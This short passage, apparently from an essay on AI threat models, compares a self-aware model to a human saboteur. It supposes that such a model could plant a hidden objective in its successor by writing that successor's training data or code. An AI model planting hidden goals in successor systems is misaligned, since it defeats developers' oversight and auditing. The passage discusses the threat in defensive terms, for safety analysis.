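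Even an aware model has less power than a human saboteur, because it did not write its own weights. It can choose its actions, but it can't easily lock a hidden objective behind a digital signature or make its activations unreadable to any auditor. It would have more power if it wrote the training data or code for its successor, because it could plant an objective there. Developers would have to defend against it as they would against any other hostile author.
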